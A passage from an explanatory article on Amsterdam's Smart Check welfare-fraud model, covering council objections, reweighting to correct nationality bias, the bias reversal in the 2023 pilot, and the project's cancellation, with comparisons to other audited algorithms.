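Anke van der Vliet put this question to the city more plainly: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" She belonged to the Participation Council, in which up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and that the city used algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council said that around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

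The city removed age and some other variables. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right, but the council mainly objected to having the pilot system at all, and removing variables didn't address that. Under Curto and Comim's proposal, representatives of the people affected could have ended the project at the first stage, but Amsterdam's council could only give advice, and development continued for another 20 months.

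### Corrected for nationality, reversed in the pilot

The first large test used recent applications but had no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

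To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model learned between faulty applications and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share.

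The city didn't try to correct any other gap, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. It found that the model, which already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, now did so by a wider margin. The city couldn't have noticed the effect on parents, because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by migration background could still hide discrimination against, for example, migrant women.

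In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The caseworkers' mistakes had followed the same pattern. The model also flagged more people than planned. This may be partly because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the cut-off was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal in bias harder to explain.

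Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If both shares were twice as high, the same relative difference would appear by chance about one time in thirty. So the pilot gave the city reason to worry that the model was biased against women, but it didn't settle whether it was.

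The city's documents are more favourable to the model than the journalists' account. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with over the same period. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the system, marks it as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

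Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city had required itself to prevent unintended discrimination, and it could not be certain that it had. De Koning wanted about another year of testing, but more testing couldn't have produced certainty, since no sample can prove that a gap is exactly zero. If the city had set the largest acceptable gap for each group before the pilot, along with the number of applicants needed to measure it, the alderman could have judged the results against those limits. He might still have stopped the project. He told the council that he would have found a pilot with enormous bias very hard to justify, and in a recent scandal Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud.

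The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. When it was stopped, applicants went back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes had disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals in the city's test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process".

### Which systems get investigated

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, compares group metrics with the legal test for discrimination. It describes the classical approach as one that treats fairness as an optimisation problem. Amsterdam did this when it adjusted the weights until one gap closed.

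Smart Check provides limited evidence about causes because the applicants and the period changed between the tests along with the weights. McConvey and colleagues isolated the effect of the group label better in the Ontario study, but they used a replica that did not affect how any student was treated. The health-care algorithm is the clearest of the three deployed cases because the hospital was using the score to fill a programme, and the researchers could see who was just above the threshold and how ill they were.

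We can't use these cases to estimate how often a bias definition changes the verdict on a system, because nobody picked them at random. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health, which they describe as a rare opportunity. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code immediately, at a time when the city was confident that the model was fair. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material for other investigations. Researchers are also drawn to disputes, and they have little reason to recalculate anything for a system whose groups and outcome nobody has questioned.

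Some organisations haven't measured bias at all. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Human decisions get even less attention. When Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, it promised a report on their biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.
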